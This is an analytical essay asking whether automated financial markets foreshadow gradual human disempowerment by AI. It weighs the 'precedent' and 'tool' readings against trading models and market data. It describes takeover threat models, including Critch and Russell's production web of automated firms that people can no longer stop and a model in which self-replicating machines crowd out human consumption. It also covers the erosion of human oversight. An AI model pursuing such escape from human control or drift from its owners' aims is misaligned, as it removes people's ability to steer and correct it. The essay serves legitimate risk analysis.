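# Algorithmic financial markets as a precedent for gradual human disempowerment

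## Automated trading and the claim that it foreshadows human disempowerment

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides some or all of an order's timing, price, size or direction. Programs now place most of the orders in many large financial markets. High-frequency trading is the fastest kind, with programs that react within milliseconds or microseconds and hold what they buy only briefly. Pension funds, banks, hedge funds and specialist trading firms all rely on some form of algorithmic trading, and their staff could not place or track most of the resulting orders manually.

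Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) see automated financial markets as an early sign of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over society's main systems through many small handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover. This is the precedent reading, in which people are starting to lose the ability to follow and steer a social function. The rival tool reading is that trading programs remain instruments of human owners, who set their goals and can stop them. Which reading fits better depends largely on which decisions are made by people and which by programs when someone buys a share.

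### One order, from the saver to the order book

A nurse with a workplace pension, for example, decides at most how much to pay in and which of a few funds to use. The pension fund's trustees decide how to divide the money between shares, bonds and other assets, and they hire an asset manager to run the shares. They give the manager a mandate, the written terms for what the manager may do with the money. Economists call the fund the manager's principal, meaning the person or institution on whose behalf a trader, manager or program acts. People decide at every step, though a manager whose mandate is to track an index has little to decide.

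*The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes how a portfolio manager's decision to buy shares is carried out. The manager enters the order in the firm's order system, where software checks it against the firm's own rules and the regulator's, and may merge it with colleagues' orders for the same stock. A trader then sends the order to a broker's execution algorithm, which splits a large order into small ones to limit its effect on the price. The trader can set the start and end times, a limit price above which the algorithm must not buy, and a cap on the order's share of market volume.

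The program then chooses when to send each small order, at what price and to which trading venue, how long to leave it there and whether to display it. Orders typically go to an exchange's order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and usually by time of arrival. Suppose the best offer to buy stands at $50.00 and the best offer to sell at $50.02. The program can buy shares at once for $50.02, or post its own bid at $50.00 and wait for a seller. The other party to the trade is often a market maker, a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices, here two cents a share. In modern share markets the market maker is often a high-frequency firm. Its staff write the pricing program and limit how much it may hold, and the program sets each quote. After the trade, software at the asset manager divides the shares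 among its funds by rules that staff set in advance.

Beason and Wahal used one large broker's records to study four standard algorithms that 961 institutions traded with between 2012 and 2016. The average order sought to trade $287,000 over 84 minutes. The algorithms split about 2.3 million such orders into more than 300 million small ones, too many for anyone to approve one at a time. Their choices affected what investors paid: when the share of small orders that accepted the other side's price rose by one standard deviation, expected trading costs rose by 10 to 23 percent. Even orders that only waited in the order book moved the price, by 0.84 basis points (hundredths of a percent) within ten seconds. This reflects both price discovery, the process by which trading brings information into prices, and the limits of liquidity, or how much people can trade quickly without moving the price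 far.

On this path, people decide what to buy, how much, and the worst terms they will accept, and the program decides how to carry out the purchase. A high-frequency firm that trades for itself leaves more to its program, which also decides whether to trade and in which direction. A claim that is true of one kind of trading program may therefore not hold for the other.

AI trading agents take over more of the decision than earlier trading programs did. According to *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), the older programs followed explicit instructions and did not interpret news or weigh changing objectives. An AI trading agent, often built on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots), chooses and carries out a series of trading steps by itself. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 such systems for trading options, which are contracts that give the right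 to buy or sell at a fixed price. Seventeen could execute trades without requiring human action on each order, and only 3 required a person to approve every order in every documented configuration. Thirteen could incur unlimited losses. Banks have been more cautious. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), a review of bank deployments and regulators' surveys, found that full delegation to AI remains rare at the top levels of decision-making.

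### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the general argument, as an alternative to scenarios in which a powerful AI system abruptly seizes control. It has six claims:

1. Large societal systems such as economies and states broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' dependence on human labour and thought.
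3. If the systems come to need people less, both supports weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. Economic power buys political influence, for instance, which brings more economic power.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

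The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer a system, such as voting, striking, boycotting or regulating. Implicit alignment means that a system tends to serve people because it cannot run without their work, thought or consent. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them educated and tolerably content, even if it holds no elections. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue, and so answer less to their citizens, as an example of what happens when this dependence weakens. They think people underrate implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

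The mandate, the limit price and the trader's power to cancel are explicit controls on a share order. When clerks and floor traders handled every order, firms also depended on people who could notice an odd instruction, query it or refuse it. Automation can remove much of that dependence while leaving the explicit controls in place. It is less clear how much the public lost by this, since floor traders also made errors and some cheated customers.

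Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich and may grow richer, but their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Nothing in the record of automated trading resembles absolute disempowerment, so finance is at most a precedent for the relative kind.

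Kulveit and colleagues mention trading only twice, both times in passing. They list it with product recommendation and logistics as a field where people have already delegated some choices, though they call the amount small. Later, when discussing absolute disempowerment, they suggest that financial markets might move "too quickly for human participants" to engage with them. In one sense this has already happened, because nobody can compete by hand with a market maker that changes its quotes in microseconds. But the nurse's pension fund takes part through its programs, and an average order takes 84 minutes, which gives a trader time to watch it and cancel.

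Their account of what drives the process is more relevant to finance. In this account, no AI system has to seek power. Companies that keep strict human oversight lose ground to companies that hand more decisions to AI, and each company acts sensibly from its own point of view. Trading firms have faced this pressure for decades.

Chin (2025) explicitly presents a market event as a precedent in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which pairs AI risks with historical analogies. Chin describes gradual loss of control as a process in which smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken a system until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The paper classifies the risk as unintentional, non-linear and the product of many interacting agents. Its analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when leading US share indices plunged and rebounded in less than half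 an hour. Chin concedes that the crash killed no one and did not reduce human autonomy. The resemblance is in the timing, since markets failed within minutes after adopting high-frequency trading over a period of years.

That supports a narrower conclusion than the one Kulveit and colleagues draw. In their account, people can lose influence without any accident and do not regain it, whereas the indices in Chin's example recovered the same afternoon. In Chin's own causal pathway, AI displaces workers, who lose their income and then their autonomy, and no part of the crash corresponds to this. A crash can show that people failed to foresee how their programs would interact, but evidence that they have lost the power to steer markets has to come mostly from ordinary trading days and from what happened after the crashes.

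### The case for each reading

The case for treating automated trading as a precedent is strongest when it starts from competition. A firm that waits for human approval trades at worse prices than one that does not, so each firm gives its software a little more control, and the market becomes too fast for people to follow without anyone having chosen that outcome. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argued from millisecond price data that this is a different kind of market rather than a faster version of the old one. They reported an abrupt transition to an "all-machine phase" in which people can no longer intervene in real time and there are many extreme price events, each lasting less than a second.

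Interaction between programs makes the problem harder. Programs may herd, with many acting alike at once because they copy one another or respond the same way to the same signal. *A new sociology of humans and machines*, which uses high-frequency trading as one of its examples, argues that in networks of people and machines, nobody can deduce the collective outcome from the behaviour of either alone. The market might therefore be outside anyone's control even if every owner controls their own program.

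On this view, people could be disempowered even if they remained the owners. In *Also very rough response*, an online reply to a critic, Jan Kulveit compared future owners with the British monarch, in whose name the tax office collects revenue that the monarch does not direct. Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, pictured a hundred layers of companies between a supplier of raw materials and the people it ultimately serves. If each layer departs slightly from what the one below it wants, the hundredth may be far from what those people want. Alexander's example from finance was a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, to profit from the time light takes to travel between the two markets. Alexander could not say which human need this served, but still expected people to remain the "stockholders of last resort", and so partly agreed with both readings.

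*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the general case for seeing automated systems as tools. It argues that few real-world tasks require superhuman speed, and that for those that do, engineers build narrow automated tools to handle the fast part "while humans retain control of the overall system". Its example is nuclear reactor control, but a market maker's quoting program also fits. The paper rejects the idea that control requires a person to approve every action, because in most settings that person ends up approving actions without real scrutiny, or whoever requires the approval loses to a less careful competitor. It favors audits, live monitoring, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold.

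*From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies the same outlook to trading firms. It describes layered oversight, with circuit breakers that act within milliseconds, daily risk reviews and quarterly governance changes. The paper also claims that firms with transparent oversight suffer fewer flash crashes, but it supports this with a legal proposal for closer supervision of the largest firms rather than a count of incidents. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee likewise holds managers responsible for the trading programs they deploy.

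Tom Davidson makes the argument from ownership in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the post that Kulveit replied to. He argues that people will still own capital even if their labour loses its value, and that AI can invest it for them as venture capitalists do for clients today. He adds that competition gives nobody a reason to let AI systems own the capital themselves, and that a slow process leaves time to notice problems and respond. Davidson does expect wealth and power to become concentrated in fewer hands. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is ten times more likely than a future in which the technical problem of aligning AI is solved but everyone is disempowered anyway.

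Kulveit answered that people can keep formal power while losing real power. Another participant objected that kings lost real power through revolts and the threat of them, which they could hardly have failed to notice. Davidson asked why officeholders would not see the change coming and adjust the goals of their AI systems. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that giving each person a loyal AI assistant would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, because companies and states are strategic agents too.

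Pension savers had almost no say over individual trades even when people did the trading. This is mostly because they delegate decisions to trustees and managers, a practice older than automated trading. Finance is a precedent for disempowerment by machines only to the extent that automation has further reduced savers' say, or has taken power from the trustees, managers and regulators who used to hold it.

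### Five questions

The two readings predict different answers to five questions about an automated market.

| Question | Tool reading | Precedent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the programs' goals? | Identifiable people choose goals and limits, and can change them | Competition leaves firms little choice of goals |
| Who gains? | Savers and other end investors share in lower costs and better prices | The fastest firms take most of the gains, or spend them on the race for speed |
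| Who can stop the programs in time? | Staff, or limits that staff set beforehand, halt them before serious harm | The harm is complete before anyone can act |
| Who can explain what they did? | Firms and investigators can reconstruct events and agree on causes | People understand single programs but not the market |
| Can people reverse the delegation? | Firms or regulators can narrow or withdraw it at a bearable cost | No firm can step back alone, and joint attempts fail |

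The easiest evidence to find about goals is weak. A trader who types in a limit price has set a goal, and so has an owner who asks for profit, but both facts are consistent with either reading. Stronger evidence against the tool reading would be that staff wanted slower or simpler programs but could not afford to run them, or that they could not say what their own program was optimizing for. The precedent reading would be less plausible if firms with quite different aims survived side by side, or if clients could change their instructions and reliably get different behaviour.

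Gains alone are a poor test of control, because in relative disempowerment people prosper from a system they no longer steer. But the nurse's low trading costs do weaken the further claim that markets have drifted away from human needs. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some studies found that certain types could worsen periods of stress. If a few fast firms turned out to keep most of the benefit, that would support Davidson's worry about concentrated power more than it would support either reading, since some people would be firmly in charge.

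The tool reading requires that limits hold when something goes wrong. It does not require that a person be able to interrupt a trade that takes microseconds, which no one can do. Evidence against this reading would include cases in which a firm had limits but losses continued anyway, and cases in which staff saw the problem but lacked the knowledge or authority to act. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) uses the term nominal oversight for a reviewer who cannot genuinely contest what the system produces, and such a reviewer should not count as someone who can stop it. Evidence against the precedent reading would include failures that people contained quickly and then guarded against with tighter limits.

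Both the individual trading programs and the market as a whole have to be explainable. A firm may understand every line of its code while investigators with full records still disagree about why prices moved. If algorithmic markets are a precedent for disempowerment, that gap should persist. An agreed explanation, reached soon enough to change the rules, would count against this reading. A comparison by Narayanan and Kapoor suggests why it matters whether causes can be traced. They observe that vehicle makers are blamed for visible failures and have to improve, whereas researchers struggle to trace social harms to a social media feed, and the companies that run the feeds have arguably neglected safety.

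Reversal is the hardest of the five to judge. A single firm that went back to manual trading would lose business, but that proves little about human control, since a shop that gave up its electronic till would lose business too. A better test is whether exchanges or regulators have slowed or restricted automated trading, made the change last, and kept the market working at a tolerable cost. Success would count against the precedent reading. The tool reading would be weaker if traders always found a way around the restrictions, or if nobody still had the skill to trade once the programs stopped. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* recommends that firms delegate more only when a decision is verifiable, reversible and bounded enough given its consequences. A single share order usually meets that standard, because a trader can sell tomorrow, at some cost, what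 the program bought today. A whole market's move to machine speed is much harder to assess by that standard, because firms and regulators made it in many steps over many years.

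## Theory: why competing firms hand decisions to faster machines

Concern about machines that outpace their owners predates electronic markets. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people who are free to switch a machine off may still fail to do so in time, because it may finish before they notice what it is doing and understand why that is harmful. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, learns six months too late that production should have stopped, and goes bankrupt.

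Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". High-frequency trading firms are in this position every day because their staff can set a program's goals and limits only in advance. They are better off than the bottle maker in one respect, because their daily accounts soon show if a program is losing money, but those accounts show little about harm to anyone else.

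Recent work on AI agents makes the same point but focuses more on human overseers. The framework *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for situations where agents act faster than their overseers can follow. Reviewers come to trust the agents, tire of repeated approval requests and may eventually lose the skill to check the output. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail when agents take irreversible actions.

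Wiener advises an owner who has a choice, but he does not explain why owners who understood the danger would go ahead anyway. Economists have explained this for one case, the race between trading firms to react to news.

### The race to react to public news

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) starts from the rule, common to most large exchanges, that the exchange's computer accepts messages at any instant of the trading day and processes them one at a time, in order of arrival.

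Suppose a share is worth $50.01, and a market maker offers to buy it at $50.00 and sell it at $50.02. Public news, such as a jump in the price of a closely related security, then raises the value to $50.11. The offer to sell at $50.02 is now stale, and whoever accepts it gains nine cents a share. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while every other fast firm, seeing the same news, sends a message to buy. If there are N equally fast firms, including the market maker, each is equally likely to get its message in first, so the market maker loses the race with probability (N−1)/N. It loses half the races when there are two firms and nine in ten when there are ten.

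Economists had long attributed part of the gap between buying and selling prices to market makers' losses to better-informed traders. Here, the market maker loses money even though everyone receives the news at the same moment, and being as fast as its rivals does not protect it.

The model needs these symbols:

- s is the spread, the difference between the market maker's two prices. The market maker earns s/2 per share when it trades with an ordinary investor.
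- λ is the number of investor orders per minute.
- μ is the number of times per minute that public news changes the security's value.
- G is the average gain, per piece of news, from trading against the stale quote. If the value moves by an amount J, the gain is J − s/2 when J is larger than s/2, and zero otherwise.
- N is the number of fast firms, and c is what each of them pays per minute for speed.

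Before paying for speed, the market maker earns λ × s/2 from investors and loses μ × G × (N−1)/N in races. Each of the other firms earns μ × G/N from the races it wins. Any fast firm can take either role, so in equilibrium both roles must pay equally well. That fixes the spread:

λ × s/2 = μ × G

Investors, in other words, pay through the spread exactly what the stale quotes give away. New firms keep joining until a share of the prize only just covers the cost of speed, and this fixes total spending:

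N × c = μ × G

Suppose investors send nine orders a minute, each for 100 shares, and news arrives once a minute and moves the share's value by ten cents. The spread is then two cents. Investors pay half the spread, or one cent, on each share, which comes to $1 an order and $9 a minute. The firm that wins the race to trade on each piece of news gains the ten-cent move minus the one-cent half-spread, which on 100 shares is also $9. If speed costs each firm 90 cents a minute, $9 a minute is enough to support ten firms.

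| Dollars per minute | Market maker | Each of the nine other firms |
|---|---|---|
| From investors | +9.00 | 0 |
| From races | −8.10 | +0.90 |
| Cost of speed | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Profit | 0 | 0 |

The firms spend all of the investors' $9 on cables, aerials and computers. If the price of speed halves, ten more firms join, but the spread stays at two cents and total spending stays at $9. If every firm becomes twice as fast, investors still pay the same.

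Budish and colleagues compared a futures contract traded in Chicago with a fund whose shares trade in New York, both of which track the same index of 500 large US companies. The two prices move together almost perfectly over an hour but are almost unrelated over a millisecond, because news of a change in one city takes time to reach the other. In that time, a fast firm can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of these price gaps fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the median profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. They found about 800 such opportunities a day and estimated that this pair of securities was worth roughly $75 million a year to the firms racing to exploit the gaps. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13.

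Competition, which usually erodes an easy profit, only raised the speed a firm needed to collect this one, as the model predicts. The estimate comes from quoted prices, so it describes what a fast enough firm could have earned, not what any firm did earn. Later measurements on the London exchange recorded the races themselves. A gap of 97 milliseconds was already too short for a person to react to, so the data begin after firms had handed this decision to programs, and they show fast machines displacing slower ones. That machines displaced people for the same reason is a safe inference, since a trader who needs a full second to click would lose every race, whether trying to collect the profit or acting as a market maker.

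### Why no firm can slow the market by itself

The ten firms in the example could agree to give up their fast connections. Their chances in each race would stay equal, the spread would stay at two cents, and each firm would save 90 cents a minute. But any one of them could break the agreement, spend the 90 cents and win every race, worth $9 a minute. Each firm knows that the other nine could do the same. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because all the firms would be better off if they all held back, but each gains by breaking the agreement.

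A firm that withdraws alone does not slow the market for long. It saves 90 cents a minute but gives up the 90 cents it was winning, so its profit stays at zero. The nine remaining firms would then each win $1 a minute while spending 90 cents, which attracts a newcomer, and the market is soon as crowded and as fast as before. In the model, firms can therefore quit, but none can slow the pace while staying in the market. Real firms are less free to quit because they have already paid for their equipment. Kulveit and colleagues described this competitive pressure in general terms, and in this case economists can state its size.

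### A change to the exchange's rule

Budish and colleagues propose to remove the race by changing the rule that causes it. Under their design, called frequent batch auctions, an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction in which all trades happen at the single price that balances supply and demand.

A tiny head start would then rarely matter. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than the market maker could profit only if the news broke in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, which happens one time in a thousand. Even then, it would have to outbid other fast firms for the same 100 shares, because all their bids enter the same auction. The bidding would raise the price to about $50.11, which is what the shares are worth. Since stale quotes would no longer lose the market maker money, the spread in the model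 falls to zero. Real spreads would not fall so far, because market makers also bear the risk of holding shares and of trading with people who know more than they do. In exchange for narrower spreads, investors would wait up to a tenth of a second to trade.

In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that batch auctions would probably make very brief crashes less likely, because more orders would be available near the current price. This claim is more tentative than the rest of their argument, since their model contains no crashes. They also observed that continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast.

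The proposal is relevant to human control because it attributes the race to one rule, which people could rewrite. It would not bring human traders back, though, because nobody can bid by hand in ten auctions a second. Firms would still need machines to trade, even if they no longer had a reason to make them faster than their rivals' machines. Trading firms also cannot introduce batching themselves. An exchange has to adopt it or a regulator has to require it, and exchanges earn money from the race by selling fast data feeds and space beside their computers.

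### The production web

*TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI (Critch and Russell, 2023), applies a similar competitive logic to a whole economy in a story about a "production web". Companies buy software that advises their managers and later replaces them. Firms that keep people in charge cannot match their automated rivals' prices, and fail. Automated companies in materials, construction, transport and manufacturing come to supply one another with everything they need. Their goals are a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating business leaders, and nobody can identify those goals by inspecting its parameters. Boards of directors cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or placating them. By the time the boards can tell, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them.

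Critch and Russell divide the story into four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is useful to those who use it.
2. Competition pushes firms to automate their own work and to prefer automated partners, which complete deals faster.
3. People fail to agree on when to slow down.
4. The automated firms form a closed loop, have no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and eventually do harm.

The 2010 flash crash is their real-world example of harm for which no one was chiefly responsible. They note that people were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage.

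The trading model supports the claims that competition pushes firms to automate and that they cannot easily agree to stop. It does not support the idea that automated firms prefer to deal with one another. Traders on an order book are mostly anonymous and cannot choose whom they deal with. If they could, the market maker in the example would choose the slow investors, who bring in $9 a minute, over the fast firms, which take away $8.10. Market makers in the United States do pay brokers to send them small investors' orders.

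Fast trading firms also depend on the business of slower traders, many of whom act for savers such as the nurse with the workplace pension. If investors left the market and only fast firms remained, λ would be zero, and the market maker could avoid losses only with a spread so wide that no one would gain by trading against it. With no money to be made, the race would end. Because markets still need people's savings, they keep some implicit alignment with people for as long as people own those savings.

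The model does not include drifting goals. Its firms seek profit throughout, and their programs do exactly what the owners want. The waste arises because the owners want to beat one another, so perfectly obedient machines would not reduce it. Drift does arise in a different model, by Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe in *An Economy of AI Agents*. In that model, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest, and the market cannot perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, machines produce only machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

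Trading programs do not copy themselves, and an owner whose program pursued something other than profit would probably see the result in the accounts. The misdirection in finance is milder. Investors in the example pay $9 a minute for speed that is of no use to them, even though every program runs as its owner intended. At least in the model, that cost does not grow as the machines get faster.

### Whether there was any control to lose

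The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives reasons to doubt that people ever controlled markets. He was arguing against central planning, on the ground that no planner could gather the knowledge that an economy uses. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and tens of thousands of users economise on it, though hardly any of them know the cause and nobody has given an order. Hayek called this a marvel, and thought the problem was how to "dispense with the need of conscious control" and still get people to do what is useful. On this view, no one ever steered prices, so it makes little sense to complain that people have lost control of them.

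In the essay, Hayek counts arbitrageurs who exploit local price differences among those who perform a useful service. He also objects to the habit of treating gains from better knowledge of communications as almost dishonest.

The same essay also contains the best reply. In Hayek's account, prices work because they combine what many people know about their own circumstances. A shipper knows of a half-empty vessel, an estate agent of a passing opportunity, and a manager of an idle machine. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which reconstructs the argument, stresses that such knowledge is often tacit, so its holders would struggle to state it as general rules, and that it may go out of date before a central authority could use it. People supplied the judgments that prices combined, even though nobody directed the prices. If programs supply those judgments instead, people lose real influence,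 though no one person ever held it.

People have lost little of this influence to the speed race. The racing firms all see the same public news, so the winner only adds information that the market maker was about to put into the price anyway. Hayek's defence of the arbitrageur fits these firms badly, because he had in mind people who knew something that others did not. Someone has to keep prices in Chicago and New York in line, but it is hard to see who benefits from having it done 90 milliseconds sooner. Portfolio managers still often judge what a company is worth when decisions are slower.

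Programs that analyse companies could displace more human judgment than programs that compete on speed. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) models investors who combine public records with a private clue, such as something one of them learned by visiting a supplier. An investor trades on the clue with a strength of β/(γv), where β is how much the clue changes the forecast of the asset's payoff, γ is the investor's aversion to risk, and v is the remaining uncertainty about the payoff. Better AI works out more from the public records, so the clue adds less and β falls. The fall in v encourages larger trades, but Shimao proves that under certain conditions the fall in β outweighs this effect when investors first deploy the better AI. In one calculation, the precision with which prices reveal private news fell from 2.47 to 2.26 on deployment, and to 2.07 after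 investors retrained their programs on the new prices.

In simulated markets with neural networks, however, wider use of advanced AI raised the forecasting value of seeing the price by 12.4 percent for an observer with limited tools, and lowered it by 6.8 percent for an observer with advanced ones. The price reflects analysis that the weaker observer could not have done. Shimao also gave two language models the same private estimate of a company's earnings surprise. Across 50 cases, the newer one, GPT-6.1 Sol, moved its forecast about 6 percent less than GPT-5.2 did. Most of this evidence comes from models and simulations, and it supports only a modest form of the reply to Hayek, that what people discover for themselves still reaches the price but may have less influence on it.

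Shimao's results also suggest that the pressure to buy better AI, unlike the pressure to buy faster machines, may ease as the technology spreads. In the simulated markets, the benefit of upgrading to better AI fell by 44 percent as other investors adopted it, because prices already reflected much of their analysis. In the speed race, the prize stays the same however fast the firms become, so a firm can always gain by being slightly faster than the rest.

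Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that shop for people and sometimes misjudge what those people want. Prices still reflect people's wishes if each buyer is small and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. They no longer do if the agents share a bias, which could well happen when many investors rely on the same few AI models.

Hayek's argument also concerns institutions. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* points out, it presupposes competition and property rights. Nobody controlled the price of tin, but legislatures, courts and exchanges set the rules for trading it. Batch auctions would be another such rule. If automation threatens human control of markets, the power to set these rules is the control most worth defending.

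### Does the speed race count as a social mechanism?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, on sociological grounds. Jedlička argues that these scenarios extend technical trends and treat people as onlookers, with feedback that only makes matters worse and nothing that slows the process or provokes conflict. Past technical changes have met resistance and political intervention. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, Parliament settled a contest between rival railway gauges in 1846, and screenwriters have gone on strike over the use of AI.

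Jedlička thinks the scenarios lack social mechanisms, the recurring causal processes through which actors, institutions and meanings affect how people adopt a technology and what follows. These could include how people interpret AI, organised support and resistance, early choices that become hard to undo, differences between legal systems, and emotional attachment to AI or resentment of it. Jedlička adds that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval and redirect its development before it exists, and calls this the social singularity.

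The speed race meets much of the demand. Budish and colleagues specify the actors, what they want, and the institution, continuous trading, that makes them compete on speed. The same computers would produce a different result under a different exchange rule, so this is not technological determinism. The model also includes feedback that slows the process, since firms stop joining once a share of the prize no longer covers the cost of the equipment. Continuous trading resembles Jedlička's example of the railway gauges because exchanges and firms have built their businesses around it, and they may change together only if a public authority makes them.

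The model leaves out meanings and conflict. Its investors cannot protest, its firms cannot lobby and it has no regulator, so it explains why the pressure exists but does not predict how long people will put up with it. Jedlička does not specify when each mechanism would decide the outcome, and accepts that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Organised resistance seems most likely where losses are large and visible, as when people lose their jobs, but investors in the example lose only one cent a share, which most would never notice.

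## Market data: speed, price accuracy and trading costs

Researchers can use records from a real exchange to test the model of the speed race and to compare what investors lose in these races with what automation has saved them. They can also measure the share of trading that programs carry out, although the figure depends heavily on what they count.

### How much trading programs do

The most careful public counts of automated trading cover futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, used the US futures regulator's access to transactions at CME, the world's biggest exchange company. They found that the automated share of volume had risen in every major product group since the previous two-year period, including from 54 to 68 percent in metals. The broker Angel One reported more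 recent figures from India's National Stock Exchange in *Algo Trading Now Makes Up 57% of Equity Cash*.

| Market | Share done by programs | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency futures, CME | 84% of volume | Nov 2016 to Oct 2018 | Haynes and Roberts |
| Share-index futures, CME | 74% of volume | same | same |
| Interest-rate futures, CME | 71% of volume | same | same |
| Metals futures, CME | 68% of volume | same | same |
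| Energy futures, CME | 67% of volume | same | same |
| Agricultural futures, CME | 56% of volume | same | same |
| Shares, India | 57% of trades | April 2025 | Angel One |
| Futures and options, India | about 70% of trades | year to March 2025 | same |

These counts include futures on US Treasury bonds, which are counted as interest-rate futures, but not trading in the bonds themselves.

Figures for US shares are rougher. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, noted that the German exchange Xetra had begun to flag automated orders but US markets had no equivalent. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* repeats estimates of 60 to 73 percent of volume for US shares and 40 to 50 percent for European ones, but attributes them too vaguely to check. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, cite a textbook that puts the US figure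 at 92 percent for 2019, as well as estimates of between 26 and 61 percent for high-frequency trading alone in various years from 2006 to 2018.

Some of this disagreement comes from what each study measures. An older study by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, covered 100 shares in nine countries. It attributed about 60 percent of orders to high-frequency trading but only 22 percent of the value traded, according to WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report*. For futures, a second study by the US regulator's staff counted trades instead of volume. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* reported that livestock was the only one of eight markets in that study where programs made less than 70 percent of trades. By volume, the programs' share for grains and oilseeds was 55 percent.

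Global Trading's *FX Algos Adoption Up 25%*, an undated report on currency markets, puts the share of volume executed electronically at about 80 percent. That figure does not measure automation, because a trade counts as electronic even when a person clicks on a price.

The largest source of confusion is the difference between carrying out a decision and making one. The broker's algorithms that Beason and Wahal studied split each institutional order into about 130 small ones, so a count of orders would include 130 automated events even though a person chose the share and the amount. *AI and the stock market* (Goehmann, 2025), an interview published by the London School of Economics, gives an estimate that 60 to 70 percent of trades are "conducted algorithmically" and treats this as meaning that programs decide the vast majority of trades, which does not follow. Supervisors have also differed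 over definitions. In February 2026 ESMA issued guidance, partly to clarify what counts as algorithmic trading, after national authorities had diverged in how they supervised it (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, 2026).

None of these figures measures the share of investment decisions that programs make. Volume also gives extra weight to traders who hold positions briefly. A firm that buys and sells the same contract forty times in a morning adds eighty trades to the count and owns nothing at the end. Haynes and Roberts found that large automated traders in many futures closed half of their positions in much less than a day, and often within a minute, while manual traders held theirs much longer. Programs also did a smaller share of the complicated trading, with 77 percent of simple trades in the main US share-index future but 32 percent of trades that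 combined several contracts.

### What automation saved investors, and what races cost them

Trading in US shares became both cheaper and more automated in the early 2000s. Automation could have lowered the costs, or programs could have moved into shares that were already cheap to trade. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found a way to separate the two explanations in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). Until 2003, a specialist on the New York Stock Exchange floor published each share's best buying and selling prices by hand. The exchange then introduced software, a few shares at a time, that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. Programs could react faster in the shares that had the software, so for several months the researchers could compare those shares with ones that didn't have it yet.

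No record showed which orders came from programs, so Hendershott and colleagues estimated algorithmic trading from the number of electronic messages, adjusted for trading activity. They followed New York shares over five years. When a share got automated quotes, its message traffic rose. In large companies' shares, both the quoted spread and the spread traders actually paid then narrowed. Market makers also lost less to better-informed traders, and more new information reached prices through revised quotes rather than trades. The result is clearest for large companies, and the software was slow by later standards.

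That matters because most of the saving came early. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) accept that the move to electronic markets made trading cheaper, but note that costs fell mainly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. They set out to measure the cost of the later race from milliseconds to microseconds.

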